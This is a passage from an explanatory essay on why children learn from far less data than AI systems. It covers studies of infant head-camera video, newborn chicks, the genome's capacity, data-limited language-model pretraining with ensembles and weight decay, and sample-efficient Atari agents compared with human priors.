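The evidence from deafblind people is weaker than either essay's discussion suggests. Reed (1996), in *The implications of the tadoma method of speechreading for spoken language processing*, describes deafblind people who learned a full range of spoken-language skills by placing a hand on the speaker's face and feeling the movements of speech. But many deafblind people could see or hear when they were younger. *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities* distinguishes people who became deafblind after acquiring language from those who, since infancy, have had too little sight and hearing to begin developing language without special support. Most people in the second group have multiple disabilities, so a poor result there may reflect neurological damage rather than a lack of sensory data. Skei, Skei and colleagues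 (2024), in *Cognitive potential of children and adolescents with CHARGE syndrome and deafblindness*, wrote that nobody had yet supported with evidence the assumption that deafblind people have the same cognitive potential as others. They set out to test it with a sample of 15 young people who all had the same genetic syndrome.

### Training machines on what children see

Giving a machine the child's own view is another way to test the sensory explanation. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues did this in 2024 with 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy called Sam wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their network learned to assign similar internal codes to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* reports that the network picked the right picture out of four 62 percent of the time, compared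 with 25 percent for guessing. It did well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room". A follow-up with two more children gave similar results, though accuracy varied. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such models, still treats their robustness as an open question.

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The recordings come from BabyView, the same collection of family videos from which Feng and colleagues took their transcripts. Frank and Tan's team also separated learning to see from learning words by first training a vision network, freezing its weights, and then training the part that links words to images.

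The best model identified 81.6 percent of the pictures, but its vision network had trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. A child who took in one new image every waking second would need more than a century to see that many. Vision networks trained only on the BabyView recordings did far worse, though still above chance. They could sort clean photographs of the test objects almost perfectly, so they struggled mainly in the clutter of a real home.

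These results support a narrower version of the sensory explanation, in which the senses help with concrete nouns. The *Dissolving* essay argues that a child who hears "zebra" already has a category for the animal and only needs a label for it. With good enough vision, Frank and colleagues' model could learn the names of common objects from the equivalent of about seven months of waking life. But the model ignores word order and has no grammar. The BabyLM organisers also found that adding pictures to a small text corpus has not produced better language models.

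The model also seems to progress differently from a child. One-year-olds recognise few of the test words, even though they have had more hours of experience than the model. During their second year they improve much faster than the model does with more data. This agrees with the acceleration Frank found in vocabulary checklists. Frank and colleagues conclude that linking words to sights does not produce this acceleration, and suggest maturing memory and attention, better vision and growing social understanding as possible causes.

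In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network that learned much more from the same kind of video because they changed the training task. The network is given one complete frame and random patches covering a tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and must predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network can use the patches to work out how they have moved. To find an object's outline, the researchers shift one small patch of the object, have the network predict the next frame, and treat whatever moves with the patch as part of the same object.

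After training on 868 hours of BabyView video, about three months of waking experience, the network correctly judged which of two points was further away more than 90 percent of the time. It also tracked motion and outlined objects about as well as several systems trained on human labels. A version trained on only 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it was trained on the recordings just once, in order of the child's age. A standard vision method trained on BabyView did worse on these tests.

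So poor results from children's video partly reflect the learning method. But the researchers chose the tests and wrote the procedures for extracting depth, motion and objects, which gives the network a lot of help that a baby would have to inherit or learn. The network also doesn't learn what objects are called, and because it processes only two frames at a time, it cannot remember an object that has gone out of sight.

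### Chicks in a world with one object

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with a baby. Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and kept each one for a week in a chamber where the only object was a computer-generated shape on a screen, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on, or become attached to, the first object they see. In the second week, Wood showed each chick the familiar object from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new, with an unfamiliar object on the opposite wall. The chicks usually stayed near the familiar object, even when the unfamiliar one looked more like the original view.

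Wood and colleagues then built copies of the chambers in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved about. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, reported that convolutional networks could learn comparable object recognition from these recordings, starting with 10,000 images for each type of chamber. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the image. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, obtained similar results with transformers, which do not have this spatial structure built in. The largest training set in that study had 80,000 images at 10 per second, or a little over two hours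 of viewing.

The researchers conclude that transformers are no more data-hungry than chicks, but the comparison favours the transformers in two ways. The transformers went over the images 100 times, and the researchers then trained a small classifier on labelled pictures of both objects. In the main test, the classifier had labelled examples from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and was tested on the twelfth. A chick gets no labels and has seen its object from only one range. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can extract enough information from the images for recognition, but the transformer still needed a classifier trained on labels to use that information.

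Simulated chicks that had to act for themselves did far worse. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), Pak, Lee and colleagues put 312 reinforcement learning agents in the virtual chambers and rewarded them only for finding novelty. All the real chicks imprinted, compared with 37 percent of the agents. When tested from new viewpoints, 87 percent of the chicks recognised their object, compared with 5 percent of the agents. Another 21 percent of the agents preferred the wrong object, which matched the original image more closely. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, every real chick passed a test with new backgrounds as well as new viewpoints, and every artificial chick failed it.

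Pak and colleagues' agents had very small vision networks. Their reward was also an odd choice for this task, because it taught them to look for what was new, while an imprinted chick wants to stay with what is familiar. The result is a fair comparison of whole systems, but we can infer little from it about how well a larger network with a more chick-like reward would do.

Later simulations tested which parts of the experience matter. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested whether networks trained on a simulated chick's views of one object would group new objects by shape or by colour. Untrained transformers grouped them by colour. After training, all but the smallest transformers grouped them by shape, but they failed when the researchers shuffled the order of the images, and mostly failed when the simulated chick kept its head still. Convolutional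 networks failed only with shuffled images, because their built-in assumption about space made up for the missing variety of views in the other conditions.

The design of the eye can help in a similar way. Transformers trained on video from adults' head cameras learned shape only if the researchers randomly altered the colours or turned some images grey. A simulated retina that registered colour only near its centre, as human eyes largely do, let the models learn shape without these alterations. A short genetic instruction about where to put colour receptors could therefore save an animal some learning.

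### What fits in the genome

Patel objects to treating evolution as the child's pretraining because the genome is too small to store a trained network. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Patel counts as 3 gigabytes. Each base pair is one of four possibilities, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 750 megabytes. Patel puts leading models at about 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these take up 5 terabytes, more than 6,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body.

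Zador, who described evolution and individual learning as nested loops, makes the same point about the brain's wiring and calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck. A brain with 100 billion neurons has about 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must instead specify rules that each apply to many cells. Zador argues that this can be an advantage, because a rule short enough to fit in the genome is likely to be useful in many situations.

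The genome cannot hold a vocabulary, since a baby can learn whichever language the family speaks. Its size sets a tighter limit on stored knowledge. In the earlier guessing game, each bit of prior information saved one well-chosen question. At that rate, the genome's 6 billion bits would replace the information in 1.5 billion tokens of text. That is more than ten times what a 13-year-old has heard, but only 0.015 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

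This calculation assumes a learner that extracts all the information it can from each sample, and real networks fall far short of that. They may need thousands of examples to learn a regularity that a few bits could describe, as the comparison of transformers with convolutional networks suggests. Evolution can therefore explain most of the language gap only if ordinary training wastes most of the information in its data and a few short inherited rules prevent much of that waste.

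Several kinds of rule would fit easily. The *Dissolving* essay suggests that a few hundred lines of code might be enough to train a human-level AI, given the computing power, and 750 megabytes can hold far more code than that. Aw and colleagues propose that babies inherit an architecture, a learning algorithm and fixed procedures for extracting depth, motion and objects from what the brain has learned, while the contents would all come from experience.

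A better learning rule could also explain the child's advantage, but the essay doubts that the brain has one that would help machines. Biologically plausible alternatives to the standard method of training networks have to work with slow, noisy cells that communicate mostly with their neighbours. These alternatives have not yet matched the standard method on large AI tasks. Byrnes agrees that the optimiser isn't the only factor, but expects that researchers have yet to discover the kind of learning algorithm the brain uses.

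Inherited habits of attention could greatly reduce the amount of data a child needs. Frank and colleagues used a commercial AI model to mark the moments when someone was talking about an object in view, which made up about 10 percent of their data. The word model scored 88.8 percent when trained on these moments alone, compared with 81.6 percent when trained on all the data. A baby has no trained language model to pick out these moments, but following a speaker's gaze would help identify some of them. Toddlers who are more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster, although this correlation doesn't show how much of the sensitivity is innate.

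### Innate rewards

Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, argued in an interview with Patel that evolution's more important discovery was the brain's loss functions, which set the goals of learning. A language model has one main loss function during pretraining, but in his view the genome equips a person with many, including hunger, pain, curiosity and responses to other people. These would direct a child towards useful experiences and help the child learn more from each one. Specifying a reward takes far less information than specifying the skills someone learns in pursuing it, so the genome could easily hold these loss functions.

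Chicks, for example, prefer to stay near the first object they see, so they look at it from many angles as they move. Pandey and colleagues' simulations suggest that a network needs such views to learn shape. The choice of reward also mattered for Pak and colleagues' agents. Those with one type of curiosity spent 67 percent of their time by the imprinted object, while those with another spent 50 percent, no better than chance.

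The *Dissolving* essay finds the best evidence in video games where points are so rare that an agent acting at random almost never scores. Agents that also get a reward for novelty have beaten the standard human score on such games. But these scores measure what the agents can eventually achieve, and reaching them may take an enormous amount of play. They also provide little evidence about language, where the learner can check a prediction at every word.

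Byrnes has written at length about how to design reward functions, but he doubts that they account for much of the gap and gives more weight to the undiscovered algorithm. Patel points out that trained models still need a lot of data for each new skill. This counts against the idea that people inherit knowledge, but much less against Marblestone's idea about rewards, because pretraining on text would not give a model a child's rewards.

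Even if Marblestone is right, developers would have to find the rewards before using them. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find them, with each lifetime serving as a single trial. According to the essay, general drives such as curiosity are probably simple enough for researchers to rediscover, while those that evolution tuned closely to human social life may take a lot of computing to reproduce.

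## Training on a small fixed text with unlimited computing

Because more text was usually available, developers of language models chose training methods that made the most of limited computing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3 percent a year. Several groups have therefore fixed the training text at 100 or 200 million tokens, about as much language as a person encounters while growing up, and tested how far extra computing can make up for the missing text. In the formula for learning time, they accept a higher c in return for a lower n.

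### What an infinitely large model would save

Researchers usually start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the results of many training runs.

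- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word that a writer will choose.
- A/N^α, the size term, is the extra loss from having too few parameters to capture all the regularities in the text.
- B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from having trained on a limited amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024 and got 0.35 and 0.37. With a β of 0.28, ten times as much text roughly halves the data term.

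Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing, a larger model has to train on less text. The loss is lowest when adding 1 percent to N would reduce it as much as adding 1 percent to D, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. A model with this balance is called compute-optimal, and in practice it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

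In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel asks how much text a developer could save by making such a model infinitely large. The size term would vanish, so the data term could grow by the same amount without raising the loss. In a compute-optimal model the size term is β/α times the data term, which means the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α. Because the data term is proportional to D^(−β), the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

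(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This comes to about 8.5 with the original constants and 7 with the corrected ones. Patel rounds it to 10. By comparison, training on 100,000 times less text would multiply the data term by 25. No increase in size could compensate for that, because the size term cannot fall below zero.

Many models are smaller than the compute-optimal size because small models are cheaper to run, and enlarging these models saves more text. If a model trains on k times the compute-optimal amount of text for its size, the saving becomes (1 + (β/α)·k^β)^(1/β). For k = 10, it is about 29 with either set of constants. Kim and colleagues note that some developers now use 2,000 tokens per parameter, which makes k about 100 and the saving 140 to 180. Even 180 is far below 20,000, the smallest of the ratios between a leading model's text and a person's.

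The calculation may not hold so far outside the range of the original experiments, in which models mostly saw each piece of text once. A bigger model can do worse when it is trained repeatedly on a small text, and the formula doesn't allow for this. The constant B also depends on the training method, so a method that lets the model learn more from each token could lower it.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found another result that doesn't fit the Chinchilla law. The law predicts that training on 100 million tokens instead of 400 million raises the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In their experiments, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the loss rose more for larger models. Extra parameters therefore helped less when text was scarce, so increasing size alone may save even less data than Patel calculates.

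### Are brains efficient because they are large?

The brain looks like a counterexample. It has over 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and learning changes their strength much as training changes a network's weights. Patel estimates that a leading model has 5 trillion parameters, so if each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of such a model.

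The difference in size between the brain and a language model is much greater in proportion to the data each learns from. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) divides the brain's 100 trillion synapses by the 200 million tokens an adult has encountered, which gives 500,000 synapses per token. A compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, so the two ratios differ by a factor of 10 million. Vegesna and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the gap in sample efficiency.

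*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes a way size could help. The essay draws on grokking, an effect first seen in small networks learning arithmetic. Such a network quickly memorises its training examples and fails on nearly all others, but if training continues long enough, it sometimes switches to a general method that works on new examples too. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, makes the switch more likely because memorising takes larger weights.

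Gwern suggests that language models end up close to memorising their training text because that is the nearest way to reduce the loss. A brain has vastly more parameters than its data seem to require, and if it also learns in large steps, it might move past such solutions to simpler and more general ones. A brain that learned this way would perform poorly for years and remember few details. The hypothesis would also explain why some savants can recite whole books but have trouble with abstract ideas such as the meaning of a proverb.

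Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely" to be right overall. One reason for doubt is that nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. Some neuroscience results suggest thousands, but GPT-3 has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses and seems to know far more than a thousandth of what a person does. Another is that children can lose a large part of the brain and still develop surprisingly well. This could mean that much of the brain's capacity is unnecessary, although Gwern thinks spare capacity helps it generalise. Byrnes considers the size explanation coherent but doubts it, partly because the brain's circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer and people go on learning all their lives.

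Experiments have so far tested only a small part of the range. One of the ensembles described below combines 128 networks of 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on 100 million tokens. Each network has 18 parameters per token and the whole ensemble has about 2,300, which is still less than 1/200 of the brain's ratio of synapses to tokens. Matching that ratio on 100 million tokens would take a model with 50 trillion parameters. One pass over the text would need about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of what it took to train GPT-3, so the number of operations would not prevent a first test. Fitting the model into memory would be harder, and nobody yet knows which training settings would work at that size.

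### Repeated passes, weight decay and ensembles

The simplest way to use more computing on a fixed text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes help nearly as much as the same amount of new text, and that the benefit then falls off quickly. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With too many passes, the models overfit, meaning they learned details of the training text that don't carry over to other text, and their loss on new text started to rise. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss with standard methods was 3.75.

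Much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual setting, prevented this. The loss then fell steadily with size up to 1.4 billion parameters, following the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The exponent is three times the Chinchilla law's 0.34, so with proper tuning a model gets close to its best possible loss at a modest size. The improvement was also smooth. Grokking's long delay and sudden switch therefore don't seem to be necessary for a large network to learn well from little text, though these networks were tiny compared with the brain.

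Kim and colleagues then built an ensemble by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random weights and goes through the text in a different order, so the models may learn different regularities. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model.

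The researchers estimated that the standard method would need 2.09 times as much text to match the loss of the best single model, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size, so no finite amount of computing would reach it.

Under Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles, each model in the five-model ensemble makes 16 passes over the text, for a total of 80. Training the ensemble takes about 11,000 times as much computing as training a compute-optimal model, with 10 million parameters, on the same 200 million tokens. An ensemble also takes more computing to run, because every member has to process every input. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of others, removes most of this extra computing at run time. A single 300-million-parameter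 model distilled from an ensemble of eight models of the same size kept 83 percent of that ensemble's improvement.

Whether such savings grow with the amount of text matters for the comparison with humans. When Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the fitted curves for the standard and improved methods had almost the same exponents. If that pattern continues, the savings will stay at roughly the same factor at any scale and will not grow into the thousands as models get larger.

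They report a larger saving, 17.5-fold, for further training of an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion. But the larger run used another team's settings, and better settings alone raised the average of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent. Tuning the larger run as well would probably have reduced the saving.

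Xu and colleagues found a small further gain from hiding some of the input. Alongside ordinary training, they trained their models to predict the next token from text with random tokens blanked out, which makes memorising harder. When added to strong weight decay, this improved the models about as much as having 1.3 times as much text would. It roughly doubles the computing because each batch needs a second run through the network.

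### The Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open competition to reach the lowest loss after training on 100 million tokens of web text. BabyLM uses a similar amount of text but limits the number of passes, whereas the Slowrun's unlimited track allows as many as 64 H100s, a type of AI chip, for a week. These are some of its records from 2026, with the computing given as the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran:

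| Date | Main change | Loss | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with strong weight decay | 3.402 | 6 |
| 27 February | Average of eight models | 3.264 | 54 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before | 3.126 | 128 |
| 19 March | Larger models, with more repetition of some layers | 3.045 | 704 |
| 23 April | More models and several design changes | 3.001 | 2,176 |

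On 19 March Q Labs announced a tenfold saving in training data. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens. Halfway through training, each network began running ten of its middle layers several times for each input, which added computation without adding parameters. Q Labs estimates that a machine with eight H100s does about 100 times as much computing in an hour as a standard model needs for one pass, so the March record took nearly 9,000 times the computing of one pass. The April record took three times as much again and lowered the loss by another 0.044.

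Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, found a way to build an ensemble with less training. They trained only a few networks from scratch and saved a copy of each every two passes through the text. After each save they raised the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, to push the network towards a different solution, then lowered it to let the network settle. Each new copy was trained partly on the predictions of the previous one. They used a small amount of held-out text to set how much each copy counted in the average. The ensemble matched the loss of eight separately trained models after 56 passes in total instead of 256.

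Measured by the loss, the method improved data efficiency by a factor of 12 with 256 passes and 128 saved copies, and by a factor of 12.9 with 960 passes. Nearly four times the computing therefore increased data efficiency by less than a tenth. On three question-answering tests, the average score at 960 passes was equivalent to a 16-fold improvement in data efficiency.

A factor of 12.9 is above the 8.5 that the Chinchilla law gives for a model of infinite size. The baselines differ, but the result suggests that better methods can exceed the limit Patel calculated, which applies to increasing model size under standard training. If the same factor applied to a model that now trains on 10 trillion tokens, the model would need about 775 billion, still nearly 4,000 times as many as an adult has encountered. That would close only about a quarter of the gap with humans, measured in orders of magnitude.

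Savings have been larger outside ordinary text. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) trained on repeated data about molecules, DNA and crystals, written as strings of characters. A single training run matched standard models that had up to 56 times as much data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. These savings are measured against an established method in each field, so they depend partly on how well earlier researchers had tuned that method. Such data can be slow and expensive to produce, so a given saving is worth more than it would be for web text.

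Vegesna and colleagues have extended the Chinchilla law to cover repetition and ensembles:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ − F(1 − 1/M)^μ/(N^ν·U^ε·R^ρ)

U is the number of different tokens, R the number of passes and M the number of models in the ensemble. Repeated tokens lower the data term just as new ones do, but the next term adds a penalty for overfitting. This penalty grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the text becomes more varied. The last term subtracts the benefit of an ensemble and is zero for a single model.

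With 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, the formula gives about 1.7 quadrillion parameters across the ensemble. That is nearly 7,000 times as many as the Chinchilla rule gives, and about 350 times Patel's estimate for a leading model. This is a very long extrapolation, and the best evidence that it might hold is that the team's rule for choosing training settings still worked well at 16 times the computing used to fit it.

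### Synthetic text and artificial patterns

Extra computing can also produce new training material. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a program finds pairs of related documents in the training text. A language model learns to write one document of each pair from the other, then writes new documents based on the rest of the text. Training on these new documents is meant to teach the final model what related documents have in common, which it might not learn from reading them one at a time.

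Yang and colleagues tested this with models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, on up to a trillion tokens. The synthetic documents worked better than repeating the original text. On question-answering tests, they gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much real text. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, that matches the improvement from about 6 times as much real text, rather than 12 times, because returns diminish. The final training run used the same number of tokens as the comparison run, so the extra computing went into finding pairs of related documents, training a model to write synthetic ones, and generating them. The method also relied on an existing model to find the pairs, and that model had its own training data.

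Other researchers have tried training on material that contains no language. Some used neural cellular automata, grids of coloured cells that all change at each step according to the colours of their neighbours. A small random network sets the rule, which differs for each sequence of grids, so a model has to work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. Researchers hoped that practice at finding hidden rules would carry over to language. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reviews the original experiment, in which training on 164 million tokens of these patterns lowered a 1.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity on real text by 5.7 percent. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. In a separate experiment, training on matching nested brackets lowered perplexity by about 2 percent.

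Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment with the patterns and measured a similar improvement of 5.4 percent. They then changed the range of the random numbers from which training starts. Both models improved, but the one without the patterns improved more and caught up. Much of the original gain had apparently come from making up for poor starting values.

They also gave both approaches the same total computing, and training on the patterns never beat using all of it on real text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, making more passes over the text worked better than adding any artificial material. Models gradually forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they began training on language. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve the models' performance on language.

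The patterns did help when they were added to the normal training, though this required extra computing. With the best starting weights for each method, patterns and brackets both gave an advantage at 50 and 100 million tokens of real text, but the advantage had disappeared by 1 billion. The amounts at which they helped are about as much language as a child hears. The program that generates the patterns would also fit easily in a genome, so the result gives some support to the idea that evolution could reduce the data a child needs by supplying a few simple rules. However, the advantage was small, and nobody has shown that the brain gets anything like this practice.

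## Learning an unfamiliar video game

A system that learns a game can get more data by playing more, whereas text can run short. Early systems played a great deal. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days, which amounts to about 13,300 years of play, based on the number and speed of its training setups.

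People can become competitive at StarCraft II in less than a year. AlphaStar needed far more playing time than that, but its training took less calendar time. While simulated play was this easy to generate, developers had little reason to reduce how much of it their systems needed, so researchers interested in sample efficiency had to limit the amount of play themselves.

### Atari in two hours

The usual limit is set by a test called Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. At four frames per decision, this is just under two hours of play per game. DQN used 500 times as much play per game, and MuZero used 50,000 times as much. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that the human scores come from a player who had the same amount of practice.

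Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, described a successor to MuZero that learns a world model and plans with it. The agent repeats these steps:

1. One network turns the current screen into a compact code, called a state. A second network predicts the next state and the reward that would follow a given action. Two more estimate which actions are promising and how many points the agent can expect from each state.
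2. Before each move, the agent uses these networks to look ahead. It takes up to eight possible actions and runs 16 short simulations, giving more of them to the actions that look best.
3. The agent plays the chosen action in the real game and stores the result.
4. Training brings the predicted rewards and states closer to what really happened. It also trains the action network to imitate the choices made by looking ahead, which are usually better than the network's first guess.
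5. The agent goes back to old situations and looks ahead again with its current networks. Even if it played badly at the time, it can now work out a better move and learn from that.

The simulations are unreliable early in training, so for the first 40,000 steps the agent estimates how good a situation was from the rewards it actually received. After that, it uses simulated rewards for older experience, because it was a weaker player when it earned the real ones.

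*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which uses its world model to practice, but not to look ahead during real play. The model learns from real play to reconstruct each screen and to predict what comes next, including the reward and whether the game continues. It then simulates 16 steps from a remembered situation. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the points that would come after the simulation ends. The actor learns entirely from these simulated runs. DreamerV3 was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned sequence of easier tasks. Larger versions also needed less real play, which is some evidence that size improves sample efficiency.

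Researchers put Atari scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. Across 26 games, EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, while DreamerV3 had a mean of 1.12 and a median of 0.49. But EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on only 15 games. It scored above 12 on both Breakout and Demon Attack, and these two games made up over a third of its total. It scored only 100 points in Private Eye, compared with the human player's 69,571, and 0 points in Freeway.

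In nine games, the human player beat every algorithm Wang and colleagues compared. Many of these games require a lot of exploration or a long series of actions before the player scores. More recent agents still do poorly at them. The best agent in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) scored about 1,200 in Alien, where the human score is 7,128, and about 290 in Amidar, where the human score is 1,720.

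### Whether simulated play counts as data

EfficientZero V2 trains on 256 stored situations for every decision it makes. If it looks ahead 16 steps from each, it simulates about 4,000 steps for every real one. Two hours of real play would then give it more than ten months of simulated play.

Simulated play shouldn't count towards n, the number of experiences in the formula for learning time, because it contains no new information about the game. An agent that has never opened a door can only guess what is behind it, no matter how many times the agent simulates opening the door. Simulation instead adds to c, the thinking time. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, training an agent on its two hours of play took about 3.5 hours per game.

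Byrnes argues that comparisons with the brain should include simulated play. People who go over a game in their heads are mostly not paying attention to anything else, so mental practice takes up time they could have spent getting new experience. Nobody could consciously fit ten months of it into an evening. This is a good objection if the question is whether people and machines learn in similar ways, but two hours is still the right figure for how much real play the task requires.

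Recordings of other players, by contrast, contain new information, so they belong in a system's sample count. Dreamer 4, a successor from 2025, learned to collect Minecraft diamonds without playing the real game, but it trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play.

Saving real play does little to shorten training on Atari, but it is worth much more for cars and robots.

### What people already know

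The human Atari player also had only two hours of practice, but already knew what ladders, keys and enemies usually do. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this kind of knowledge helps. They gave 40 people a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess, without explaining the rules. The players finished in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 inputs. Another 40 people played the same game with meaningless textures instead of recognisable pictures, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning agent with an extra reward for curiosity took about 4 million inputs on each version.

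The main experiment used a bigger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. A different group of 120 people played each version:

| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Textures make it hard to tell platforms and ladders from empty space | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
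| Pictures are misleading, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Textures hide platforms and ladders, and no two of these look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks replace objects, with many decoys among them | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

People's performance dropped most when they lost very general cues. People expect distinct objects to be worth investigating and things that look alike to behave alike. Infants develop these expectations in their first few months, well before they know what a key is for.

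The agent played altered versions of the simpler game. Hiding the meaning of objects, adding decoys or disguising the platforms made no significant difference. But the agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because convolutional networks respond to similar patterns in similar ways. So the agent had a prior too, though a much weaker one than people have.

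These cues explain only part of the gap. Hiding all of them made people about 11 times slower, but the agent needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people on the simpler game. At the rate of the first experiment, 20 minutes of play is about 65,000 inputs, a sixtieth of what the agent needed for the simpler game. Players of the hardest version still knew which way things fall, what the arrow keys do and that games have goals. The average may understate how long people take, since many gave up before finishing. The agent used a 2017 method, and later agents are more efficient.

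Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards. All 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Building human-like priors into a machine can remove most of the gap between human and machine sample efficiency in simple games. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula et al., 2021) compared 300 people with an agent called EMPA on 90 games. EMPA assumes that a game consists of several kinds of object, with rules for how they move, what happens when they touch and how the player wins. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games. If all were equally likely, about 125 well-chosen yes/no questions could identify the right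 one.

EMPA keeps track of how probable different sets of rules are, given what has happened so far. It uses the most probable rules to simulate the results of its actions. If two kinds of object have never touched, it plans a way to bring them together to see the result. When the researchers replaced this targeted exploration with random moves, EMPA failed on many games.

On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of the games. Tsividis and colleagues measured efficiency as levels completed per action, multiplied by the share of levels completed. An improved form of DQN that learned from scratch was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

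EMPA had two big advantages, though. It received a list of objects, positions and contacts, so it didn't have to interpret images. Its rules were also written in a subset of the language that programmers had used to write this kind of game, so its prior fit these games unusually well. The result shows that a standard method of inference can learn about as fast as people do when given a suitable prior, but not how a machine could acquire such a prior itself.

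### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Pretraining is one way to acquire such a prior, and ARC-AGI-3 tests how much it helps in a game the model has never seen. The full test has 135 games, each with several levels. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a prize competition.

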